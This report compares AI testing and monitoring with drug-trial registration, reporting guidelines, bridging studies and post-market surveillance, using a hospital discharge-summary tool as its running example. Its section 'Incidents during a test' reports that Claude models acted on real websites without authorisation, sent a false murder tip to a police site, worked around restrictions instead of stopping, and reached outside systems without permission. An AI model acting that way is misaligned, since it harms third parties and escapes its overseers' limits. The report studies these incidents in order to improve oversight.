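Because the FDA's files are complete, researchers can compare them with what doctors read in journals. Turner's group first did so in 2008, for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts:

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
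| All | 74 | 51 | 48 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The drugs still beat the placebo in the full set, but doctors overestimated how much they helped.

A later analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. The FDA judged half of them negative or questionable. Journals published 77 of the trials. Only 15 of those articles reported a negative result, and five of the 15 had abstracts that concluded the drug worked, so a doctor who read only abstracts would have found ten negative trials.

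Two of the newer drugs show how this can happen without anyone inventing data. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone on file, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. Two trials of desvenlafaxine failed on their primary outcome. Researchers published them only as a combined analysis, which used a different method to account for dropouts, and the combined result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials' original results, the combined result was not significant.

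AI testers make choices similar to those about dropouts in a clinical trial. If the discharge tool crashes halfway through a draft, for example, they have to decide whether to count that as a failure or leave it out of the results.

### How well registration has worked

In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, registrations rose by 73% within five months. US law has required registration of many trials since 2007. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises the current rules, which set the registration deadline at 21 days after the first patient enrols. Summary results are due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome.

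Reporting has improved since then. For four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. The count for the older drugs differs slightly from the one in the table. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it anyway.

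Many trials still go unreported. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an earlier finding that 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after finishing. A 2025 paper on brain cancer trials, *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, describes late and missing results as a continuing problem even though the FDA can now impose fines. By the time of Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper, more than $5 billion in potential fines had built up, and the authorities hadn't collected them.

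The law doesn't cover most registered studies. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Exempt studies include phase 1 drug trials and feasibility studies of medical devices. A feasibility study is probably the nearest thing to an AI pilot, so a country that copied these rules unchanged for AI would miss many of the tests that people later rely on.

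Registration would help most with AI tests that measure a failure rate or find no failures, since a reproduced failure counts however the team found it. Red-teamers could register the version they will test, the kinds of harm they will look for and the time they have, but not every attack, because they have to follow up what they find. A reader of a report with no failures would then know whether the team had left out other attempts.

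OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. The authority in charge of an EU sandbox already sees the test plan beforehand, so it could do for those tests what the FDA does for drug trials, though it might still know nothing about tests the developer ran elsewhere.

### What the report of an AI trial has to add

In 2020, an international group created CONSORT-AI by adding 14 items to the CONSORT checklist for trials of AI in medicine (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Researchers should state which version of the AI system they tested, whether it changed during the trial, and whether earlier studies used the same version. They should also describe the inputs they excluded, because a patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan too blurred for the software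 to read.

CONSORT-AI also covers the people who use the system. Researchers should report what skills and training users needed and how the system's output affected their decisions. They should also analyse the system's errors, or explain why they didn't. For the discharge pilot, a useful analysis would separate missing medicines from wrong doses and look for what the affected patients' records had in common, rather than just report "12 medication errors".

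CONSORT-AI is meant for randomized trials, and most pilots aren't randomized. In 2022, Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a separate guideline for the stage when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. It focuses on safety and human factors (how people work with the system). *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the DECIDE-AI checklist, which includes the intended patients and users, the current standard of care and the system's planned place in that care. The hospital could have used the checklist almost unchanged for its pilot.

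Published trials often leave out information another hospital would need. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials with 24,150 participants in total. Almost all the trials tested language models.

| What the report should describe | Reports that did so fully | Why another hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
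| The exact version and any changes to it | 23.0% | To check that it has the same tool |
| How researchers obtained and selected the inputs | 12.2% | To compare them with its own records |
| What happened when inputs were poor or missing | 0% | To prepare for incomplete records |
| Who handled the inputs, and with what skills | 33.8% | To train its own staff |
| How the output affected decisions | 51.5% | To know how much people relied on it |
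| The system's errors, or why nobody analysed them | 36.5% | To know what to look out for |

A report got credit for an item only if it answered every question under it. With credit for partial answers, the average for obtaining and selecting inputs rises from 12.2% to 46.2%, but the average for poor or missing inputs is still only 5.3%. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the output affected decisions, compared with 6 of 38 on tools for patients and other laypeople.

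An earlier review, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, examined 65 trials and found that the typical report met 90% of the checklist, but researchers often left out certain items, including the version of the AI system. A report can score highly for describing its participants, funding and statistics without identifying which system the researchers tested.

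Even a report that met every item in CONSORT-AI might not identify the tested configuration. No item covers the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a language model, or settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Only 27% of the reports included the system prompt. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. When the cases included physical examination findings, the model's leading diagnosis was right every time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at a temperature of 1. Two hospitals could therefore get different results from the same version if they used different temperatures.

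### A bridging study for a second hospital

ICH E5, a 1998 guideline from the same international body that wrote the one on manufacturing changes, gives drug regulators a procedure for using evidence from trials in one part of the world when a company wants to sell the drug in another. The alternative is to repeat every trial, which would take years and expose more patients to experiments.

The regulator in the new region first checks that the foreign trials meet its own standards. It then considers whether the drug's effects are likely to depend on factors that differ between the regions, such as genes, body weight, diet or medical practice. If not, the foreign data may be enough. Otherwise the company may have to run a bridging study, which could be a short study of how people respond to different doses or a full clinical trial. If the local results resemble the foreign ones, the regulator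 can also accept findings from the foreign trials that the bridging study was too small to reproduce, such as those on less common side effects.

The second hospital could follow the same steps. It would check whether the first hospital's report is good enough to use, then list the differences between the two hospitals, such as their patients' medicines, the layout of their records and how their clinicians check drafts. If the main difference is the record system, the second hospital could do a shadow run of 300 drafts and have a pharmacist count the medication errors.

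The hospital should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. If it wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, it can accept up to 8 errors in the 300 drafts. A tool with the 2% error rate from the first pilot would pass about 85% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would pass less than 5% of the time. The pharmacist may also find kinds of errors that the first hospital's clinicians missed, so the two hospitals should count errors in the same way before comparing their rates.

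To find out whether its clinicians catch errors as well as the first hospital's did, the second hospital would also have to plant some.

If the tool passes, the second hospital can more reasonably use the rest of the pilot's findings, including its list of known failures. Findings about rare failures are the least likely to carry over. With drugs, biology gives some reason to expect that people who respond alike to a dose will have similar side effects. There is less reason to expect that a tool with the same rate of medication errors at two hospitals will have the same rare failures at both, especially if some depend on the record system. Finding no example of a particular failure in the 300 drafts would rule out only rates above about 1%.

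### Incidents during a test

Testers of AI systems can also borrow the rule about adverse events, because a test can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The company considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

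In one test on 18 July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Testers had told it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The tip had been marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

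If testers had scored that run only on whether the model completed its task, they might have counted it as a success. An adverse-event log would list the tip separately, whether or not anyone thought the model was to blame. In most of the cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which it could do again in other settings. A company that plans to let the same model fill in web forms should hear about this even if the incidents did little damage. It would also need to know how many runs the testers examined, since a list of incidents alone doesn't give a rate.

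Finding incidents afterwards is less reliable than recording them at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents in which Claude had reached outside systems without permission. In August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained another incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as serious.

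Drug companies also have deadlines for reporting what they find. In the United States, a company that suspects its drug caused a serious and unexpected reaction during a trial must generally tell the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The false tip was much less serious, but a developer could similarly set a deadline for telling outsiders that a test has affected them, with less time for worse incidents.

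An incident can also change what later tests are able to show. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). That protects outsiders, but a test on imitation websites is weaker evidence of how a model will behave on real ones. Anyone comparing results from before and after the change needs to know about it.

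### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Patients in a drug trial take practically the same tablets at the end as at the start. Conventional medical AI usually stays fixed during a trial too, but developers often update general-purpose models without announcing it. Ko and colleagues note that several versions with different strengths have been called "GPT-4". The same model can also behave differently on a public website and through a direct connection for software developers, because the website may add hidden instructions or a search tool. Researchers who report only that they tested "GPT-4" may have given their participants several different treatments.

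The dose is also harder to define. A drug trial measures it in milligrams, but the hospital can't describe its clinicians' exposure to the tool just by counting drafts. A clinician who checks every line against the record relies on the tool much less than one who signs after a glance. Chatbot users also write their own inputs, and Ko and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the order of the information altered models' accuracy by 5% to 18%.

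Drug trials also enrol participants and follow them up, whereas the developer of a public chatbot may not know who its users are. Some of the people affected, like the police in Philadelphia, may never have used the system. The hospital claims that no summary harmed a patient, but if nobody contacted the patients or their family doctors after discharge, it wouldn't have known about any harm, and the 600 summaries don't support the upper limit of 0.5%.

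Tests of language models need better records than drug trials do, because the models change often and may be gone by the time anyone reads the results. A doctor who knows a drug's name and dose knows roughly what the trial's patients took. To know as much about a tested language model, the doctor would need the version, the date, the means of access, the system prompt and the settings. Once the supplier retires the model, nobody can recover those details by testing it again.

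Some of this is also easier with software than in medicine. A computer can log the configuration automatically, and the hospital can run a stored patient record through a later version of the tool, whereas a researcher can't return a patient to the same state of illness to test another treatment. Storing test cases adds a privacy risk, but it is small for a hospital, which already holds its patients' records.

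Follow-up still takes people's time, but a sample is enough to start with. The hospital could call the family doctors of 150 randomly chosen patients from the pilot. If the doctors would have known of any harm and none of them did, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 2%. That is four times the limit from 600 summaries that nobody followed up, but the hospital would have evidence for it.

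## How does surveillance after release confirm or overturn test claims?

Calling 150 family doctors is a small example of post-market surveillance, the planned collection of evidence about a product's safety and performance once it is in use. Drug regulators have depended on it for decades because they approve drugs knowing that trials leave some questions unanswered.

### Why approval is provisional

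Most trials that lead to FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. If none of 1,000 patients develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 333 by the rule of three, which would mean 3,000 cases among a million users. A harm that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial of any size. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail older people and patients with several illnesses, although doctors will later prescribe the drug to many of them.

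Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted a safety event when a drug left the market for safety reasons, or when the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or issued a safety communication to doctors and the public. About a third of the drugs (71) had at least one event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

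Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Far more often, the drug stayed on sale with a new warning, so surveillance narrowed the original safety claim without overturning it.

The proportion of drugs with a safety event depends heavily on what counts as one. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, found that 69.2% had a safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a serious one, such as a boxed warning. A similar count for AI systems would depend on whether it included every fault a supplier quietly fixed.

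The FDA grants accelerated approval to promising drugs for serious diseases on less complete evidence. In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs approved this way had about 2.2 times as many safety events as others. But drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless.

Surveillance can also confirm what the trials found. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies, 22 of which measured how well a drug worked in ordinary use. None of the 22 gave a result clearly inconsistent with the phase 3 trials. However, none had a comparison group, so if 40% of patients fell ill, nobody could tell how many would have done so without the drug.

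### Reports, registries and required studies

The cheapest form of surveillance is to let doctors, patients and companies report problems. This works well for unusual reactions, because one doctor may notice a reaction that almost never happens without the drug. But voluntary reports don't include the total number of users, so they can't give a rate of harm. Forty reports could come from a thousand users or a million, and another 400 cases may have gone unreported. Reports also increase after a news story, even if the harm hasn't become more common.

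When a drug causes a common illness, the harm is especially easy to miss if surveillance relies on doctors to report suspected side effects. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

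A registry lists everyone who received a product, so researchers can calculate how often it fails. The joint registry for England and Wales records hip replacements and later operations to replace them. In 2010 its figures showed that surgeons had replaced about one in eight of DePuy's ASR hips within five years, and the company recalled the product. Researchers can get similar figures for drugs by linking prescriptions to hospital records. They still have to allow for differences between patients, since a drug may look dangerous because doctors give it to sicker people.

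Regulators can also require further studies when they approve a drug. Of 110 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. These studies can answer a precise question, but they often come late. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker complete another trial. The trial's results showed no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. A December 2022 law lets the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

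A hospital could have the same difficulty if it introduces lighter review and promises to study it afterward. Once every ward depends on the time saved, managers have less reason to finish the study or act on a bad result.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices often enter use with less evidence than drugs. The FDA had cleared 1,357 of them by December 2025. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a planned start. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

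In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate earlier research found for all devices cleared by the same route.

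Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall, so the 43% figure doesn't mean that 43% of devices failed in that year. One device can have many recalls. Many of the devices were also new, so there had been little time for late recalls.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests on patients before clearance, or grant clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

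A later study makes it less clear that the missing validation was to blame. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. As in the earlier study, recalls were more common among devices with no clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). But manufacturers had also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone, a difference Lee and colleagues hadn't adjusted for. After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

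Recalls are also an incomplete record of failure, because somebody has to notice a fault first. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's incident database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports, but a hospital running the same search would have found no warning either.

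The reports that do exist can be too vague to explain what went wrong. Eighteen devices had at least one report with the code for "insufficient information", and manufacturers had recalled nine of them. In the full analysis, devices with such a report had about three times the risk of recall, although the 95% interval ran from 0.9 to 12.9. Reports about how people used a device showed a similar pattern. A regulator should therefore follow up a vague report, because the missing details could turn it into a clear warning.

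Regulators are trying to get better information. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests on stored data aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. It asked hospitals and companies what they measure in use and what prompts them to look more closely. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) extended its voluntary reporting network to errors involving AI. On 3 December ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. It is looking for American hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

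Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for all medical devices in 2025. The regulator, the MHRA, says the rules are still based on the assumption that a change in performance is a distinct, detectable event, whereas an AI system may get worse gradually. It also says manufacturers lack clear advice on what to monitor, how often, and which changes should worry them.

### Turning a test result into an alarm

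Suppose the discharge hospital has introduced lighter review after a study in which 1% of summaries still contained a medication error when sent. To monitor that claim, the hospital first needs a measure, such as having a pharmacist check a random sample of sent summaries against the patients' records and count those with a medication error. Counting clinicians' own corrections wouldn't work, because corrections also become rarer when clinicians stop checking.

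The baseline is the 1% from the study. The alarm threshold is the number of errors in the sample at which the hospital will act. The hospital should also decide in advance how it will respond, for example by returning every ward to full review until somebody finds the cause. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker similarly urged buyers of AI devices to decide who can take one offline, Health Data Management reported.

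The hospital, which sends about 460 summaries a week, wants to notice if the error rate doubles to 2%. If the pharmacist checks $n$ summaries and the error rate is $p$, the chance of finding at least $c$ faulty ones is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The hospital picks the lowest threshold $c$ that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the rate is still 1%. It then works out how often the same threshold would catch a rate of 2%. At 50 checks a week, the choices look like this:

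| Summaries checked | Time needed | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the rise | Extra faulty summaries sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 weeks | 4 | 2% | 14% | 9 |
| 300 | 6 weeks | 7 | 3% | 39% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 20 weeks | 16 | 5% | 85% | 92 |
| 2,000 | 40 weeks | 29 | 3% | 97% | 185 |

The hospital needs to review about 1,000 summaries to have a good chance of noticing that its error rate has doubled. At 15 minutes each, this would take a pharmacist 250 hours. A monthly audit of 100 summaries would have about a six in seven chance of missing the change in any given month.

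The table's figures are for a rise that begins at the start of a batch. If the rise begins halfway through a batch of 1,000, the chance that this batch triggers the alarm falls to about 43%.

A running score, which statisticians call a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, avoids this problem. Each faulty summary adds 68 points, each correct one subtracts one point, and the score never drops below zero. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred summaries add 68 points and subtract 99 on average, so the score tends to stay low. At 2%, they add 136 and subtract 98, so it climbs until it reaches the level at which the hospital has chosen to act. A lower level gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

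An alarm doesn't necessarily mean the tool has got worse. If the original 1% came from 6 errors in 600 summaries, the true rate could have been from about 0.4% to 2.2%, so a later rate of 2% may have been the tool's error rate all along. Whether or not the tool has changed, the hospital can no longer rely on the 1%, but going back to an earlier version would help only if it has.

### Changes that matter to patients

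Octopath, software in Britain's AI Airlock that looks for dividing cells, shows why an alarm threshold can't be based on statistics alone. It found about 91% of the dividing cells it should have found, a measure called sensitivity. According to the MHRA, this figure varied noticeably from week to week, and the explanation given was a change in the patients.

Even if a test's true sensitivity stayed at 91%, a laboratory that checked 100 known positives a week would, by chance alone, measure it at between about 85% and 97% in most weeks. With 10,000 independent positives, a fall from 91% to 90% would clearly be more than chance variation, but it might not change any patient's treatment. A fall to 75% for one kind of tumour would probably matter much more, even if that tumour were so rare that overall sensitivity hardly changed.

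Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans together with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. It was still a research tool when it joined the Airlock. An important change in its performance could be impossible to detect. Each clinic sees few patients with these diseases, and although a genetic test can show whether the software was right, the result may take a long time and is often inconclusive.

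Suppose a clinic gets 20 clear genetic results in a year, and Eye2Gene is expected to be right for 80% of patients. The clinic might raise an alarm if Eye2Gene is right in 12 or fewer of those cases, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its accuracy were still 80%. If its accuracy fell to 60%, the clinic would have only a 58% chance of raising the alarm after a full year. The 20 patients might also be easier cases than those whose genetic tests were inconclusive, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

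Clinics could pool their results to get an answer sooner. They should also agree before deployment on what to record, as participants in the MHRA's workshop recommended, because missing details are hard to reconstruct after something goes wrong.

Clinicians should decide how large a change would alter patients' care, and statisticians can then work out how many cases are needed to detect it. If the clinic will never see that many cases, it needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting the change, such as having a specialist confirm every result.

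The hospital may also need more than one threshold. Doubling the number of missing vitamins is much less serious than doubling the number of wrong doses of blood thinner. For this reason, members of the MHRA's expert committee proposed weighing the frequency of errors together with their severity. But each additional measure raises the chance of a false alarm, just as a drug trial with many outcomes is more likely to find an effect by luck.

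### Cheaper signals

A pharmacist's check is slow, and in many businesses the right answer arrives months later or never. A bank that approves a loan can't know straight away whether the customer will repay it. Engineers therefore often watch for changes in the data going into a model. However, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that these changes are only weakly related to how much worse the model's predictions become.

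The same change in the data can also have different causes. Leest and colleagues use a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If recorded listening falls, people may be losing interest, or a fault may have replaced some users' activity with zeros. In the first case, more customers really are likely to leave and the company may need to retrain the model, but in the second it needs to repair its data.

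Researchers tested how accurately a company can estimate a model's current accuracy by reweighting old results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was wrong by only 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the researchers simulated a data fault. That was worse than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed, which was wrong by 0.09. If a hospital's records suddenly show patients taking half as many medicines, somebody should check the connection to the pharmacy system before doing any statistics.

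Language models could also do the checking. The FDA has awarded a $1.29 million contract to test this on radiology reports from a million examinations, with several models acting as a jury (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

Even a fairly poor automatic checker could help the hospital notice a rise in errors sooner. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty summaries but also 2% of good ones. When the true error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of summaries it flags rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%. The hospital would therefore need about 3,500 summaries, instead of 1,000, for the same 85% chance of noticing the change. But the checker can read every summary the hospital sends, so it would reach 3,500 in less than eight weeks, while the pharmacist's sample takes 20 weeks to reach 1,000.

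This works only if the checker is stable. If an update changes the tool's writing style and the checker starts to flag 2.8% of good summaries, the hospital will see the same rise without any new errors. A checker may also overlook the same mistakes as the model it checks. The MHRA concluded that this method isn't enough on its own, so the hospital would still need a pharmacist to check some summaries, including ones the checker had passed.

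### General-purpose models

The hospital knows what its tool is for and can compare each summary with a record, but the developer of a general-purpose model often has neither advantage. If someone asks a chatbot whether they can deduct an expense from their taxes, the log contains the question and the answer but doesn't show whether the answer was right for that person or whether they acted on it.

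Privacy limits what the developer can examine. Some customers pay for a service that doesn't store their conversations, and people may reasonably object to a stranger reading the rest. Software can sort conversations and report only totals, but then a person can't easily check whether it sorted them correctly.

People may also disagree about what counts as failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to a similar risk of reoffending in each group. More data about the system couldn't settle which kind of fairness mattered. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that "safe" is even less well defined for today's AI systems, so an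 auditor has to choose a measurable requirement before monitoring can show whether a system meets it.

Some harms happen where the developer can't see them. A criminal can ask a model for a polite message about an overdue invoice and send it to thousands of people. The request looks like ordinary office work, and the victims may never have used the model and may not know it was involved. Police and banks might learn about the fraud, but they usually can't tell which system wrote the message.

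When a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that make up the model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer doesn't even have logs of how those copies are used, so it can't count their failures. It can publish a warning or a better version, but it can't recall the copies.

A business that builds on a model often sees failures that the developer doesn't. The discharge hospital can discover a wrong dose because it has the patient's record, while the developer sees at most the text. But the developer may recognise a pattern that looks like bad luck to each customer. A fault that occurs five times a year at this hospital would occur about 1,000 times a year across 200 hospitals of the same size.

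Observations from different hospitals can be combined only if the hospitals report them. According to Katten (2026), the FDA has raised the possibility that a medical device manufacturer might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as its own software. A manufacturer that rents the model would need the supplier's help to do this.

### Harm before the alarm

Surveillance finds a harm only after it has happened to somebody. Downing made this point about drugs in Pharmacy Times: the risks emerge about four years after approval on average, so many patients take a drug before anyone knows about them. In the hospital example, an alarm that works as intended still comes after about 92 additional faulty summaries. If the error rate rises by $\Delta p$, the hospital sends $v$ summaries a week and it takes $t$ weeks to notice, the expected number of extra faulty summaries is

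$$\Delta p \times v \times t$$

The hospital can reduce this number before it knows whether anything is wrong. If it first extends lighter review only to wards that send 100 summaries a week, and the pharmacist still checks 50 of them, the same 20-week delay allows about 20 extra faulty summaries instead of 92. This also supports staged release, as long as the hospital waits for each stage's results before starting the next.

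Surveillance after release is much less reassuring when a single failure would be a disaster. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, an accurate incident report doesn't undo it. Before release, the developer needs evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards will hold, because a promise to watch it closely isn't enough. If the weights will be public, the safeguards also have to survive attempts to remove them.

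A promise to monitor can also make weak tests more acceptable. Accelerated approval gives patients earlier access to drugs that may help them, but it also allowed Makena, a drug whose confirmatory trial found no benefit, to be sold for 12 years. A hospital could similarly skip its study of lighter review because a pharmacist will check samples afterwards. Without a baseline from that study, a pharmacist who found a 2% error rate wouldn't know whether it was new.

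More testing beforehand can't replace surveillance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one draft in 5,000, the hospital would have to check about 15,000 drafts in its pilot, more than seven months of discharges from every ward.

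## What should the record that follows the system contain?

A pharmacist who finds medication errors in 2% of next year's summaries can't tell whether anything has changed without knowing what the pilot found, which version of the tool it used and how the summaries were reviewed. The handover record is the set of documents that states what testing showed, for which configuration and conditions, and when those claims lapse. The EU and California already require documents that contain some of this information, but they wrote the rules mostly for regulators and the general public, and a hospital that has bought a tool needs other information.

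### What an EU sandbox leaves behind

When a developer leaves a sandbox under the EU's amended AI Act, the authority that supervised the testing must provide an exit report covering the activities, their results and the lessons learned (text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The developer can also ask the authority for written proof of the activities successfully carried out in the sandbox. It may use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

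The authorities that police products on sale and the bodies that certify them must take these documents "positively into account". A sensible reading is that assessors have to use the sandbox results and shouldn't make the developer repeat sound tests, but may still reach an unfavourable conclusion. A literal reading would be an odd way to weigh evidence, since an exit report can describe a serious incident.

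For good reasons, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed sandbox rules, the authority evaluates each project against the objectives in that project's sandbox plan. The plan may cover only some of the Act's requirements, so a project can meet all its objectives without anyone checking the system against the rest. The developer can also keep changing the system after it leaves.

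The draft requires the written proof to cover the kinds of activity that succeeded, the legal requirements that the authority evaluated, and whether the project was completed. The exit report must add the main regulatory questions and how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The authority would have two months to deliver it. The list does not require the authority to state the exact version tested, the people it was tested on, or the changes that would make the results out of date. The written proof also does not cover activities that failed.

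The Commission published the final rules on 11 November 2026. Their preamble, as Europalov reproduces it, confirms that the rules regulate the content of exit reports. Under the draft, authorities were to take into account templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under the final preamble, they are to apply the relevant templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary. The format of the reports therefore depends largely on the Board, which can revise its templates as authorities gain experience.

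A hospital has no right to see any of this. The Commission and the Board may read an exit report if the developer agrees, and the report can be published only if the developer and the authority both explicitly agree. The hospital can still ask its supplier for the report before signing a contract. A refusal wouldn't prove that the results were bad, but the hospital couldn't then infer much from "tested in a sandbox".

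Few exit reports are likely to exist yet. Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, and now have until 2 August 2027. The law that amended the Act appeared only on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidelines for other developers. Exit reports are designed to spread that kind of learning, which is a different purpose from telling a buyer how one system performed.

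### What developers write themselves

Developers of the largest general-purpose models who sign the EU's Code of Practice write a Model Report for each model. They have had a stronger reason to write it carefully since 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules on such models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the developer to justify its view that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't give much help with a biological weapon because it is bad at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. That justification would no longer hold if a later version, or the same version with better tools, passed a test of that skill. Writing this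 down before release makes it harder for the developer to explain the result away afterwards.

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. As well as its results and methods, the developer must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice matters because a developer could otherwise pick its five best. If a share $f$ of the outputs were wrongly scored, the chance that five samples would include at least one of them is

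$$1-(1-f)^5$$

Five random samples have a 67% chance of including at least one wrong score if a fifth of the scores are wrong, but only a 10% chance if one in fifty is. Five samples can therefore expose a badly broken test but will usually miss occasional mistakes. To catch those, a reader would want about 150 samples. The Code lets the EU's AI Office ask for more than five.

Measure 7.6 requires an update to the report when a condition listed under Measure 7.2 comes true, when there is a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, or when a serious incident or near miss occurs. It also requires one when any development undermines the "external validity" of the evaluations, meaning how well their results apply outside the test. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before it puts the changed version on the market. Reports on a company's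 most capable models generally need updating every six months in any case, and each new edition carries a version number and a log of what changed and why.

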